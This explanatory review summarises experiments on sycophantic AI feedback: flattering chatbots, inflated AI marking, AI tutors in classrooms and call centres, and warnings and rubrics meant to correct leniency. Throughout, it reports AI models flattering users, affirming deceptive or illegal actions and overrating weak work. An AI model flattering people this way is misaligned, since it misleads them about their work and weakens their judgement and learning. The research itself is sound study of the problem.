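- All four versions also had the same instructions to identify problems with clarity, grammar and completeness. Even the flattering AI had a reason to mention faults, which many chatbots in ordinary use do not.
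- The marks came from an AI working in half-point steps, and no human marked a sample to check them. If it bunched its marks, as LLMs did with psychology essays, it could have given the same mark to emails that differed in quality.

The experiment also didn't end with an unaided test, so it can't show whether anyone became a better writer. The first draft of the second email could serve as a small test, because each person wrote it alone after receiving feedback on the first email. If people had learned less from flattering feedback, those drafts should have been worse in the flattering groups. Naveed and Fain's main comparison can't detect this difference because it adjusts for the quality of the first draft, which would remove the effect of any lesson carried over from the earlier email.

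These results conflict less with the debugging experiment than they seem to. The students were working on something they didn't fully understand, and the agreeable chatbot misled them, while the email writers mostly knew how to write a complaint about headphones. Flattery probably does the most harm when people can't judge their work without help, which is also when they have the most reason to ask for feedback.

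### How people rate an AI that disagrees with them

Naveed and Fain's other experiment was about opinions. Another 200 US adults each discussed three policies (stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics) with one of the four versions of the AI, then rated it on five-point scales. The objective version averaged 3.66 for respecting their views, against 4.47 for the strongly flattering one. It also scored lower than the ordinary version for satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26).

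Neither flattering version scored significantly higher with users than the ordinary one on any of these measures, possibly because the ordinary model was already so agreeable. A company that made the ordinary model less agreeable, however, would have had less happy users.

People may have disliked the objective version's manner rather than its disagreement. Its instructions were to push back directly, skip unnecessary praise and be brief, so the experiment can't separate the effect of honesty from the effect of curtness. A tactful version that disagreed just as often might have scored better.

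Talking to the objective version also made people more likely to lose confidence in their opinion (13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary version). However, the evidence for a difference across all four versions was borderline after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. People changed their opinions at about the same rate in every group. Because the topics have no right answer, it's unclear whether the lost confidence made people better or worse calibrated.

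These ratings come from debates about policy, and people may react differently to criticism of their work. The Japanese students were less likely to trust the positive comments than the plain ones. They had to use each comment immediately to find the right answer, so they could tell whether it had helped. Someone discussing a four-day week can't check the feedback this way, and neither can a student who asks for an opinion on a finished essay and then hands it in.

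### Feeling better than average

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people in total for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. After brief conversations with agreeable chatbots, people rated themselves more highly relative to the average person on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

The conversations were about politics, according to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), a news article about the research. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o. For some people the chatbot had no special instructions, for others it affirmed their views, and for others it questioned them. A control group chatted about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and the third added Claude and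 Gemini.

A chat about gun control could affect how intelligent people felt. But the experiments compared people's self-ratings only with other self-ratings, not with actual performance, so they are weaker evidence about calibration than they seem. Some of the people who felt more intelligent than average presumably were. Nobody had handed in any work, so the experiments also can't show whether praise for an essay makes its writer overrate it.

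The third experiment is the most useful for understanding feedback because it separated validation from information. Some chatbots gave facts on one side of the issue, and others agreed or disagreed without giving any. People became more extreme and more certain mainly because of the one-sided facts, while their enjoyment of the conversation depended mainly on validation. In Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, selected examples also raised confidence without any instruction to praise. Both results suggest that a warm tone is less dangerous than one-sided information. People have difficulty noticing that information is one-sided. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments saw agreeable chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

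Another widely quoted result concerns personal conduct, though it is often taken to be about feedback on work. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) describes the study as being about interpersonal advice. A model that tells someone they were right to lie to a friend may still mark an essay strictly, as several models did in the comparisons with teachers.

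The 49% is also a relative figure. If humans affirmed 40% of the actions, the models would have affirmed about 60%, not 89%. The figure therefore isn't evidence that AI inflates marks by half or praises half of all bad work.

Cheng and colleagues also ran experiments with 2,405 people, in which agreeable AI advice left users more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair a conflict. The advice therefore affected how people judged their own behaviour in a conflict. This makes a similar effect on how writers and programmers judge their work more plausible, but the experiments didn't measure that.

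### Overestimating scores earned with AI

People also overestimate how well they have done when AI helps them, whether or not it flatters them. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic questions from the admission test for US law schools. Participants had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once per question. Before and after the test, they estimated how many questions they would get right with ChatGPT's help, how many without it, and how many ChatGPT would get right alone.

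| Questions right out of 20 | Estimate before | Estimate after | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant with ChatGPT | 15.96 | 16.50 | 12.98 |
| ChatGPT alone | 16.54 | 17.74 | 13.65 |
| Participant without ChatGPT | 11.64 | 11.61 | 9.45 (a separate group of 3,543 people) |

Participants overestimated their scores by 3.5 points on average, which Fernandes and colleagues round to 4. Before seeing any questions, they had already expected to score nearly 16, which accounts for about 3 of those 3.5 points. ChatGPT's responses during the test can't have caused that part. Participants seem mainly to have overrated ChatGPT and then judged their own results by what they expected of it. They may also have been overconfident in their own ability, since their estimates of their scores without ChatGPT were about 2 points above the average for people who took the test alone.

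Taking the test did little to correct them. Their average confidence was 82 out of 100 on questions they got right and 77 on questions they got wrong, so their confidence was a poor guide to which answers were correct. People who reported more technical knowledge of AI were slightly less accurate about their own scores, though the relationship was weak.

Fernandes and colleagues also examined the common pattern in which the weakest performers overestimate themselves most, and they conclude that it disappeared with AI. In the raw figures, though, the lowest-scoring group still overestimated by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. The conclusion depends on a statistical model that adjusts for regression to the mean and for the cap of 20 points on estimates.

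*Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes a follow-up with 452 people that addressed two weaknesses of the original experiment. The researchers ran groups with and without AI at the same time and offered a bonus for estimating one's score correctly. The group with AI again scored higher. It also overestimated its results again despite the bonus, so lack of effort in estimating is an unlikely explanation. In the chat logs, most people pasted in the question and accepted the answer without much challenge.

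Both experiments studied AI help rather than AI praise. ChatGPT answered the questions but did not assess participants' answers, and the researchers never varied how warmly it responded. The results are still relevant to inflated feedback because someone who already overrates both the AI and the work they did with it has little reason to question the AI when it calls that work excellent. Testing whether praise increases the overestimate would require comparing a flattering chatbot with a plain one.

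Using AI doesn't always lead to overconfidence. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test. Those who had worked without AI underestimated their scores by an average of 0.93 questions, and those who had used AI with no added safeguards by 0.53. Three other groups, who used AI with prompts to reflect on their work, rewards for effort or both, fell in between, and the differences between the five groups could easily be due to chance. In Fernandes and colleagues' experiments, participants were instead estimating a score that ChatGPT had helped them earn, so a mistaken view of ChatGPT directly affected their estimates.

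## Trials of AI tutors and AI feedback in teaching and at work

AI tutors and AI feedback helped students in some trials, made no measurable difference in others and lowered grades in one large university trial. The researchers never randomly assigned people to strict or lenient feedback, and they recorded something close to leniency in only two trials. Researchers at the University of Michigan counted the praise and criticism in comments on essays, and a team studying a call centre counted the mistakes that AI and managers reported to staff. There is very little evidence on whether AI feedback makes workers more skilled.

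### A university trial in which grades fell

In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) tested an AI tutor on 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. They grouped 30 instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which of them would add the tutor to their course website. The tutor ran on GPT-4o and answered questions using course materials the instructor had selected. The other instructors' students did not have the tutor but could presumably still use ChatGPT.

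The table compares sections of the same course with and without the tutor.

| Outcome | Difference with the AI tutor (SD) |
|---|---|
| Final grade | −0.37 |
| Pages viewed on the course website | −0.37 |
| Days active on the course website | −0.51 |
| Recorded participation | −0.90 |

On a test with a standard deviation (SD) of 15 marks, a drop of 0.37 SD is between 5 and 6 marks. The estimated loss was larger for students whose parents had not been to university. Homework scores didn't rise either, which is unusual because AI often improves people's work while they have access to it.

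The most likely explanation is that the tutor displaced other study. Participation, which covers discussion posts, quizzes and handing in assignments, fell more than anything else. In the classes with the tutor, students who used it were more likely than non-users to say they asked the instructor fewer questions. Some of this displacement is harmless, since a student who asks the tutor about a deadline doesn't need to look it up, but chatting with a tutor doesn't replace handing in an assignment.

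Inflated feedback would probably have produced a different pattern from the one in Maryland, where students took part less. Students who are told that a weak draft is excellent should still hand it in, perhaps after too little revision. But false reassurance could have contributed, for example if the tutor told students that they understood a topic and they then skipped the quiz. Finding out would require checking how the tutor replied to students who were wrong, as Kasneci and Kasneci did with simulated students.

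Final grades are also an imperfect measure of learning. Many courses give credit for assignments and quizzes, so skipping them can lower a grade even if the student knows just as much. The instructors presumably set the grades themselves, and some are stricter than others. Random assignment balances strict and lenient graders on average, but with only 30 instructors, the groups could still differ noticeably in how strictly they were graded.

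The university had no obvious reason to want this result. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the tutor was Maryland's own and that the provost, a co-author of the paper, asked for the trial before offering the tutor to all 40,000 students.

Barshay contrasts it with another study by Liu, of a maths tutor called Goblins that an Arizona school district offered to 6,000 pupils. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. But nobody assigned pupils to use it more or less, so the regular users may have been keener on maths to begin with, and the two results don't really conflict.

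### Choosing the next problem

A trial with high school students in Taiwan had a better result. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Angel Chung and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, tested a tutor for Python programming. According to The Hechinger Report, close to 800 students took a five-month online course after school, all with the same AI tutor, which would not give away answers. Half worked through a fixed series of problems from easy to hard. For the other half, a separate algorithm chose each problem based on the student's performance so far, and these students did better on the final exam.

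Because everyone had the same tutor, the trial did not test whether an AI tutor is better than none, or whether the wording of its feedback matters. The widely quoted gain of six to nine months of schooling is a rough conversion, which Chung called "not a perfect estimate". Students with personalised problems practised for roughly an hour per module, compared with half an hour or less for the others, and the team thinks this is why they learned more.

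The trial has some bearing on accuracy, because the algorithm had to estimate how well the student was doing before it could pick a suitable problem. It based this estimate on the student's answers, edits and conversations with the tutor. If its estimates had always been too high, it would have picked problems that were too hard. Chung told The Hechinger Report that "students usually don't know what they don't know." The students who benefited most were new to Python, and they are probably the least able to judge what they need to practise.

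### Learning from a better letter

In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested people's writing after taking the AI away. In one experiment, 2,238 people had a short lesson on five principles of clear professional writing, such as using fewer words. They then either practised rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool, practised without it, or didn't practise. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI and with copying and pasting switched off.

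People who had practised with AI wrote letters that scored 0.38 SD higher than letters by people who had practised alone, although they had typed only about a quarter as much. The next day, 87% of the participants took a similar test, and the AI group's advantage was 0.41 SD. Practising alone was hardly better than not practising.

A larger experiment, with 2,997 people, compared the AI tool with human feedback. Everyone drafted a letter and revised it the next day using the AI tool, Google, or comments and edits from one of 49 professional editors, who had an average of 25 years' experience. On the final test without help, the AI group scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than the editors' group and 0.46 higher than the Google group.

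The AI group's advantage over the editors' group may be partly due to the scoring, which measured how well each letter followed the five principles the tool was built to apply. When other people read pairs of letters and chose which applicant they would rather interview, the two groups did equally well. The safer conclusion is that practice with the tool was about as useful as feedback from an experienced editor, and available immediately.

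The tool rewrote each learner's letter and left the learner to compare the two versions. It didn't assess the letters, so it couldn't overrate them. In a further experiment, people who only looked at a letter the AI had revised improved as much as people who practised with the tool, which suggests that they learned from the example. A good example shows learners the gap between their work and a higher standard, but a chatbot that calls a letter excellent without revising it gives them nothing to compare their work with.

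People who practised with AI in Lira and colleagues' study did not become overconfident. After the test, they rated their own writing about the same as the other participants rated theirs. In Fernandes and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, people overestimated scores they had earned with ChatGPT's help. Lira and colleagues' participants had just written a letter on their own, which may have given them a more realistic idea of what they could do.

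### Other trials with students

Other trials of AI tutors have had mixed results and used different comparison groups. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, 2025) randomly assigned 334 university students to a textbook alone or a textbook with an AI tutor. The tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD on a test with rewards for good results. Students who could use it from the start did better than those who had to read on their own first, so restricting access to AI doesn't always protect learning.

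In the summer of 2025, 165 students aged 13 to 15 got maths help from a human tutor, an AI model called LearnLM or pre-written hints. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* reports success rates on later, harder topics of 61% after human tutoring, 66% after LearnLM and 56% after the hints. Human tutors supervised LearnLM and approved about three-quarters of its messages with little or no editing. They could therefore have removed misplaced praise before a student saw it, which nobody does for a student using a chatbot at home.

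*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* describes a trial by Pankiewicz and Baker in which some of 248 programming students got GPT-4o's explanations of compiler errors, the messages that appear when a computer can't translate a program into a form it can run. The rest got only the standard messages. On a test two months after the first, with the AI feedback switched off, students who had had it finished their assignments significantly faster. The feedback could hardly have flattered students, since they could all see that their programs had failed.

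*A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* found no significant effect on interest, confidence or performance in an introductory marketing course. *Does AI Change How Students Learn?* describes a semester-long experiment in which the instructor, who writes as rojasc, let one section of a course use AI and banned it in another. Students with AI said they felt more confident and efficient, but they did no better on supervised exams.

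The students' greater confidence without better results could reflect worsening calibration, but the trial didn't test this directly, because students described how they felt about studying and did not predict their exam scores. Each group also had only one section, so the time of day or the mix of students could also explain the difference. An ordinary course trial could test calibration by asking students to predict their scores just before a supervised exam, which would take a minute.

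Guidance on how to use AI may matter as much as access to it. *Beyond Access* compared statistics students who used an LLM with guidance, used one freely or had no LLM. In practice sessions, when LLM help was available, the guided group had no consistent advantage. On one of the quizzes taken without LLM help, it scored 23 points higher than the group with no LLM (95% confidence interval 5 to 39) and 16 points higher than the group that had used one freely (0 to 33). On the final exam it scored about 14 points higher than both, but chance could explain those gaps.

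Studies without random assignment are harder to interpret, because students who struggle may ask for more feedback. *It's Complicated* (2026) followed students through a programming course that used three models and three styles of AI feedback. Feedback was associated with better next attempts in some comparisons and worse ones in others. Students who had seen AI feedback on a part of the course were less likely to solve the matching part of the final project. The paper doesn't conclude that the feedback harmed them, because some differences existed before they saw any.

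The opposite bias is also possible. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025) tested people training to be tutors, who could choose whether to use the feedback. Learners who choose to read feedback may be more conscientious than those who don't, and would probably have learned more anyway.

### Counting praise and criticism in a trial

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what AI feedback contained. In an economics course at the University of Michigan, 354 students wrote two essays, got comments from teaching assistants and handed in revised versions. For one of the essays, the assistant saw an AI suggestion for each item in the marking scheme and could use, edit or ignore it, while for the other the assistant used the same scheme without AI. Lu and colleagues randomly chose which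 of the 11 assistants would have AI for the first essay, then swapped the groups for the second.

They used an LLM to sort the comments into types, and its labels closely matched those of two researchers on a sample.

| Comments on an essay | Assistant with AI suggestions | Assistant alone |
|---|---|---|
| Praise (number) | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Problems pointed out (number) | 4.07 | 3.61 |
| Solutions suggested (number) | 5.49 | 4.82 |
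| Total words | 286 | 157 |
| Comments with a supportive tone | 97% | 81% |

With AI suggestions, the comments were warmer but no less critical. In the Spanish computer science course, by contrast, AI comments on the worst answers were warm and rarely identified a misunderstanding. The difference is probably because the AI here had to judge each essay against a long list of specific requirements, and an assistant who knew the subject checked the result. The assistants changed about 11% of the AI's judgements.

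The praise count may be a little low. Assistants inserted an average of 0.91 AI-written positive comments per essay, more than twice the number of comments that Lu and colleagues' program labelled as praise. Some were probably phrases like "You've identified the role of substitutes", which the program could have counted as summary, and the assistants with AI wrote far more summaries.

Students who got AI-assisted comments improved their drafts more, and their final essays scored 5 percentage points higher (0.50 SD), or roughly two more requirements met. The AI-suggested criticisms seem to have helped more than the praise. Each extra criticism that an assistant adopted was associated with a final score half a percentage point higher, while extra praise made no difference. But assistants chose which suggestions to use, so this pattern could reflect differences between the essays as much as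 the effect of the comments.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because GPT-4o scored the essays using the same procedure that had produced the suggestions, so students who followed the suggestions were addressing the points it would check. An expert who checked 60 essays agreed with GPT-4o's scoring on about 85% of the requirements, which is reassuring but leaves room for some bias.

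The day after the final essays were due, students could take a quiz on the same economics for extra credit, and graders marked it without knowing which feedback each student had received. After adjusting for which quiz students took and other factors, Lu and colleagues found no difference in learning. Unadjusted scores averaged 59% after AI-assisted comments and 56% after ordinary ones, but the whole gap is explained by more students from the comparison group taking the second quiz, which was much harder.

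Lu and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the final essay, which could have hidden any learning that came from revising it well, but they estimate that such learning would add less than half a percentage point. Better feedback therefore produced clearly better essays but no measurable gain in knowledge. They suggest this is because students had only one chance to practise each idea. Harm from inflated feedback could be just as hard to detect after a single assignment.

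### Feedback labelled as coming from a person

People may respond to AI praise or criticism differently because they know a machine wrote it. Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, tested this with 148 adults who took a short online course in making pictures with code. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the feedback from one set of instructions, with the same balance of encouragement and correction. They told some participants that the feedback came from an AI and others that it came from a human teaching assistant. They also delayed the feedback by a minute in the human group and in one of the two AI groups, because an instant reply would have revealed that an AI wrote it.

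Participants who believed they had a human assistant spent about 28% longer on the task than those who got equally delayed feedback labelled as AI (948 seconds against 741). The difference did not meet the stricter significance threshold that Morris and Maes had set in advance because they were testing several outcomes. Participants rated the feedback about equally helpful under either label, so ratings alone would not have revealed the difference in time spent.

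A bigger problem with the comparison is that the main analysis leaves out 23 of the 50 people who were told that a human had written the feedback, because they didn't believe it. These sceptics worked less and wrote simpler programs than people who knew their feedback came from an AI. Those who believed the label may have been more trusting or enthusiastic to begin with. The two groups looked alike on the characteristics that Morris and Maes measured beforehand, such as coding experience and opinion of AI, but those can't capture every difference. Morris and Maes acknowledge that with the sceptics included, the average for the human label falls towards or below the average for the AI label. If everyone is kept in the group they were randomly assigned to, telling people that a human wrote their feedback may not have increased their effort at all.

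The experiment therefore offers only weak evidence that people work less for an AI. It doesn't show whether they discount an AI's compliments, because the tone of the feedback never varied. It also didn't test skill later. It is better evidence against disguising AI feedback as a teacher's own, since nearly half of the participants realized the label was false, and they were the most likely to skim the feedback.

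### Stricter feedback in a call centre

*The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) reports the clearest workplace experiment, which predates chatbots. It studied 265 new employees at an Asian financial company who phoned customers about overdue loans. Every day for a month, each employee got an email listing mistakes in five of the previous day's calls and suggesting what to say instead. Either an AI system or an experienced manager had assessed the calls. The company also randomly varied whom the email named as the assessor, so some employees got AI feedback attributed to a manager and others got a manager's feedback attributed to AI.

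The table shows the average amount, in local currency, that employees in each group collected per day, calculated from figures Tong and colleagues report.

| | Email named the AI | Email named a manager |
|---|---|---|
| AI assessed the calls | 11,212 | 11,882 |
| Manager assessed the calls | 9,994 | 10,489 |

Employees whose feedback actually came from the AI collected 12.9% more than those whose feedback came from managers. Employees who were told their feedback came from the AI collected 5.4% less than those who were told it came from a manager. Among employees who were told the truth, which is the relevant comparison for a company that is honest about its assessors, those assessed by AI collected about 7% more than those assessed by managers. Employees told that an AI had assessed them trusted the feedback less and worried more about losing their jobs to AI.

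The AI's feedback was also stricter. It listed about 24 mistakes per email, against 11 in the managers' feedback, and gave more advice on correcting each one. The company's pilot test had put the AI's error rate at under 1%, so most of the extra mistakes were probably real, and the managers had perhaps overlooked them or let them pass. Of these trials, this one comes closest to comparing stricter with more lenient feedback, and the employees who got the stricter feedback collected more money.

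The study can't establish that strictness was the reason, because the employees who were told about more mistakes also got more suggestions. Unlike a chatbot, the system compared transcripts of calls with a store of recommended phrases, so it had no tendency to please the person it was assessing. An LLM doing the same job could be more lenient than the managers.

The employees seem to have learned something, since they collected more even though they made their calls without AI help and got feedback only the next day. By the fourth week, employees with AI feedback had stopped making 14 to 18 of the mistakes reported in the first week, compared with 5 or 6 for the others. That comparison favours the AI, because an assessor who reports more mistakes leaves more that can later disappear. The amount of money collected isn't affected by this. But the emails continued for the whole month, so nobody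 knows whether the improvement lasted after they stopped.

In a later study at a European financial company, human trainers received the AI's analysis instead. Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, followed about 150 call centre staff in five teams through 2023. Trainers had previously picked three calls per person to discuss. In two of the teams, they began to receive an analysis of every call, including details such as time on hold and the use of filler words. Staff in those teams became about 10% faster at handling calls (17% for newer employees and 7% for longer-serving ones). Customers were, if anything, slightly more satisfied.

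The staff never used the AI themselves, so these gains are also evidence of skill rather than live assistance. But only two teams got the new training, and the company didn't assign it at random, so other changes in those teams could have contributed. The system sorted calls into categories the company had defined. It wrote no comments, and the trainers decided what to pass on. Fouarge and colleagues didn't measure whether the trainers became stricter or kinder, although trainers said in interviews that the data sometimes made them question their impressions of people.

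### Managers who ignore low ratings

Managers can inflate performance ratings even when an AI's scores are accurate, by using its high scores more often than its low ones. UNSW Business School's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment by Lin, Cheng and Humphreys in which 242 experienced managers each rated an imaginary employee and could adopt an algorithm's score or rely on their own judgement. About 60% used the algorithm when it gave a high score, compared with 42% when it gave a low one. Their reluctance to use low scores was linked to worry about damaging their relationship with the employee.

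When managers could change how much weight the algorithm gave to different kinds of customer feedback, the share willing to use a low score rose to 63%, apparently because they felt they understood the result better. Letting them adjust the final score didn't make them more willing to use a low one.

UNSW Business School also argues that an algorithm can make leniency worse by making biased ratings look objective. That is plausible, but the difference between 60% and 42% doesn't show it. To test it, researchers would need to compare the final ratings with those of managers who had no algorithm. The employee was also imaginary, so the managers had no relationship to protect. They might be even more lenient with a real employee.

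A lenient manager could affect employees much as a lenient chatbot would. Humphreys points out that someone whose manager glosses over poor work may carry on as before until a stricter manager takes over. But the experiment ended with the rating, so it didn't measure what the employee would have done next.

### LLM feedback for employees

Field evidence on LLM feedback to employees is only beginning to appear. The largest published result comes from Valence, a company that sells AI coaching. Its *Does AI coaching move performance?* (2026) followed 11,000 employees through a full cycle of performance reviews and reports that "power users" had 31% higher odds of moving up a performance band. The difference is probably smaller than it sounds. If 20% of the other employees moved up, 31% higher odds would mean about 25% of the power users did.

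The employees chose how much to use the coach. Ambitious people are likely both to seek coaching and to earn promotion, so the difference could exist even if the coaching had no effect. The outcome was also a performance rating, which managers often inflate, rather than a direct test of ability.

Two randomised trials that have not reported results could provide better evidence. Nuffield Foundation's *AI, performance, and wellbeing* describes a plan to test how an AI coaching tool affects the wellbeing and performance of 38,000 office employees in 96 countries over the medium term. *Human vs. AI Leadership Coaching*, a registered trial at a large financial firm, compares AI coaches with human ones and tests whether any gains in leadership skills carry over to the job. Its researchers expect people to feel that they work better with a human coach.

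Even good results from these trials would not show how inflated feedback affects workers unless someone also recorded how critical the coaching was. Nobody appears to have randomly assigned employees a frank or a flattering version of the same coach and then judged work they did without it. The two call centre studies are the best evidence that AI-based feedback can improve workers' skills, but both used older systems that listed faults and measured calls. People now ask chatbots about their reports, code and presentations, and there is no good evidence on whether a year of this feedback leaves them more or less able to do the work themselves.

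## Whether lenient AI feedback can be corrected

Schools and universities can correct an AI marker's average leniency by checking a sample of its marks, but they can't recover differences between essays that the AI missed. Warning people that a chatbot tends to agree with them lowers their trust in it without clearly reducing its influence. Developers can make models more critical, but the models may then become too harsh, and some users will like them less. The experiments with warnings and training measured effects on people, but the marking studies measured only leniency.

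### Warning people

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable. Some people saw no label. Others saw a banner saying that the chatbot was an AI, a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

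The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any outcome. The table shows how the two warnings changed people's answers, in SD, compared with no label ("n.s." means not statistically significant).

| Outcome | Warning | Warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its competence | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Seeing it as objective | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
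| Belief that they had been in the right | −0.08 (n.s.) | −0.09 (n.s.) |
| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.06 (n.s.) | −0.01 (n.s.) |

The warnings' effects on perception and influence differ less than the paper's title suggests. People's belief that they were right dropped by 0.09, not much less than the 0.11 drop in how objective the chatbot seemed. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.09 drop runs from −0.20 to +0.02, which includes a drop of 0.15, the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. The warnings may therefore have helped a little. Everyone also used the same agreeable chatbot, so the experiment can't show what share of the chatbot's influence a drop of 0.09 would remove.

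In a study by Marvel and Ju that Ibrahim and colleagues cite, warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI caused in political discussions.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood and cared for, a feeling their labels did not reduce. They also think people may accept that a warning is true but assume it applies to somebody else. Earlier research they cite found that flattery between humans still influences people who recognise it as insincere.

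A simpler reason may be that completely ignoring a chatbot's agreement leaves people with the opinion they started with. Ignoring a chatbot's persuasion does the same, but there the warning is meant to protect that opinion, which would explain why warnings seem to work better against persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning helped people resist a chatbot trying to change their views. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, likewise found that people were less persuaded when they knew the chatbot meant to persuade them.

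A student who has overrated an essay needs to lower their initial judgment of it. A banner warning that the praise is unreliable doesn't identify specific flaws in the essay, such as a third paragraph that contradicts the first.

### Teaching people to ask differently

Training could do more than a warning if it led people to type less leading requests to the model. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested this with 60 people who had little experience of chatbots. Each person did four tasks, two before the training and two after. In each task, they ranked items for an imaginary survival situation alone, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version, which the researchers compared with an expert ranking.

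All 60 participants watched a video about AI that mentioned sycophancy. The 28 in the control group then learned five general rules for writing clear prompts. The other 32 learned to watch for an AI agreeing with them and learned five rules for avoiding it, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt, asking for a critical evaluation and requesting evidence.

GPT-4o's advice depended heavily on people's first lists. These lists contained an average of 2.2 items that the experts had not chosen, and each additional one was associated with about 0.26 more such items in GPT-4o's recommendations. People whose mistakes were repeated in the advice finished with worse rankings.

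The special training changed this only superficially. The odds that GPT-4o repeated a wrong item at exactly the same rank were about a quarter of those in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.73). But it repeated just as many wrong items overall, and people's final rankings were no more accurate. Koyuturk and colleagues describe the advice as improved but report no gain in how well it matched the experts.

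With 60 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Both groups also heard about sycophancy, so the experiment compares specific training with general training and can't show how either compares with no training. Koyuturk and colleagues add that some of the copying may have nothing to do with pleasing the user, since language models tend to reuse whatever is already in the conversation. If so, asking for criticism won't stop it. Keeping the mistake out of the conversation might, but a student can't get feedback on an essay without pasting in its mistakes.

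Students can at least leave out their opinion of their work. Research published by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that models were more sycophantic in response to statements than to questions, and more so when the user sounded certain or wrote in the first person. Having the model turn the statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. For example, "I'm sure my conclusion follows" would become "Does the conclusion follow?" But a question can still reveal which answer the user has in mind. Arvin's hints were phrased as questions, such as "Is it C?", and still shifted the models' answers.

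### Rubrics, reference answers and marked examples

Institutions can correct an AI marker's leniency on some kinds of question by giving it a standard to apply. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* describes a 2024 test by Morjaria and colleagues, in which ChatGPT-4 marked 60 short answers about medical cases. Its marks averaged 0.37 to 0.47 points too high on a 5-point scale when it had no rubric specific to the question, but the leniency disappeared when it had one.

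Individual marks were still unreliable. Across the four sets of instructions that Morjaria and colleagues tried, the AI and human marks differed by at least a point in 65 to 80% of comparisons. So a rubric can make AI marking fair to the class as a whole while many students still get the wrong mark.

Lenient feedback on university essays is harder to correct. A full rubric helped none of the models that Corsi and colleagues tested. This may be because a rubric for a short medical answer can list the facts to look for, while an essay rubric has to use phrases like "critical analysis", which the marker must still interpret. A reference answer doesn't always prevent leniency either. Qwen-Flash had one for every question in the Spanish computer science course and was still lenient.

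Telling the models what share of assignments normally got each grade helped somewhat more. When Corsi and colleagues did this, the average error fell by about half a point out of 100 for Claude and Gemini. GPT-5.4 became no more accurate, and its marks, which were already too low, fell by another 0.9 points.

Marked examples show the model what work that earns a 45 or a 70 looks like. In research by Yancey and colleagues, cited by Corsi and colleagues, GPT-4 came close to human raters' agreement on short essays by language learners only when it had such examples. Rating several pieces of work side by side may help for the same reason. It spread out GPT-5-mini's ratings of job applications.

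A prompt that works in one department may fail in another. Corsi and colleagues tried 27 combinations of rubric, grade information and marking method, and the best combination differed between models. A combination's rank at one university also poorly predicted its rank at another, though the samples at each university were so small that chance could explain some of this.

### Correcting marks from a human-marked sample

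An institution can also leave the AI alone and adjust its marks afterwards. Suppose an AI has marked a large batch of essays, and a teacher marks five of them chosen at random. (A real sample would need to be much larger.)

| | Teacher | AI | AI minus 6 | Also stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay 1 | 40 | 65 | 59 | 56 |
| Essay 2 | 50 | 60 | 54 | 36 |
| Essay 3 | 60 | 60 | 54 | 36 |
| Essay 4 | 70 | 75 | 69 | 96 |
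| Essay 5 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 76 |
| Average mark | 60 | 66 | 60 | 60 |
| Average error | | 10 | 9.2 | 16.8 |

The mean bias is 66 − 60, or +6 points. Subtracting 6 from every AI mark in the batch removes the average leniency and, in the sample, reduces the average error from 10 points to 9.2.

The slope shows how much the AI's mark rises for each extra point from the teacher. To estimate it, take each essay's distance from the teacher's average and from the AI's average, multiply the two, and add up the results. Then divide by the sum of the squared distances from the teacher's average:

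slope = 250 ÷ 1,000 = 0.25

A gap of 10 points between two essays therefore shrinks to about 2.5 in the AI's marks, much as it did in Corsi and colleagues' study. The obvious way to undo this is to divide by the slope, which multiplies every distance from the average by four:

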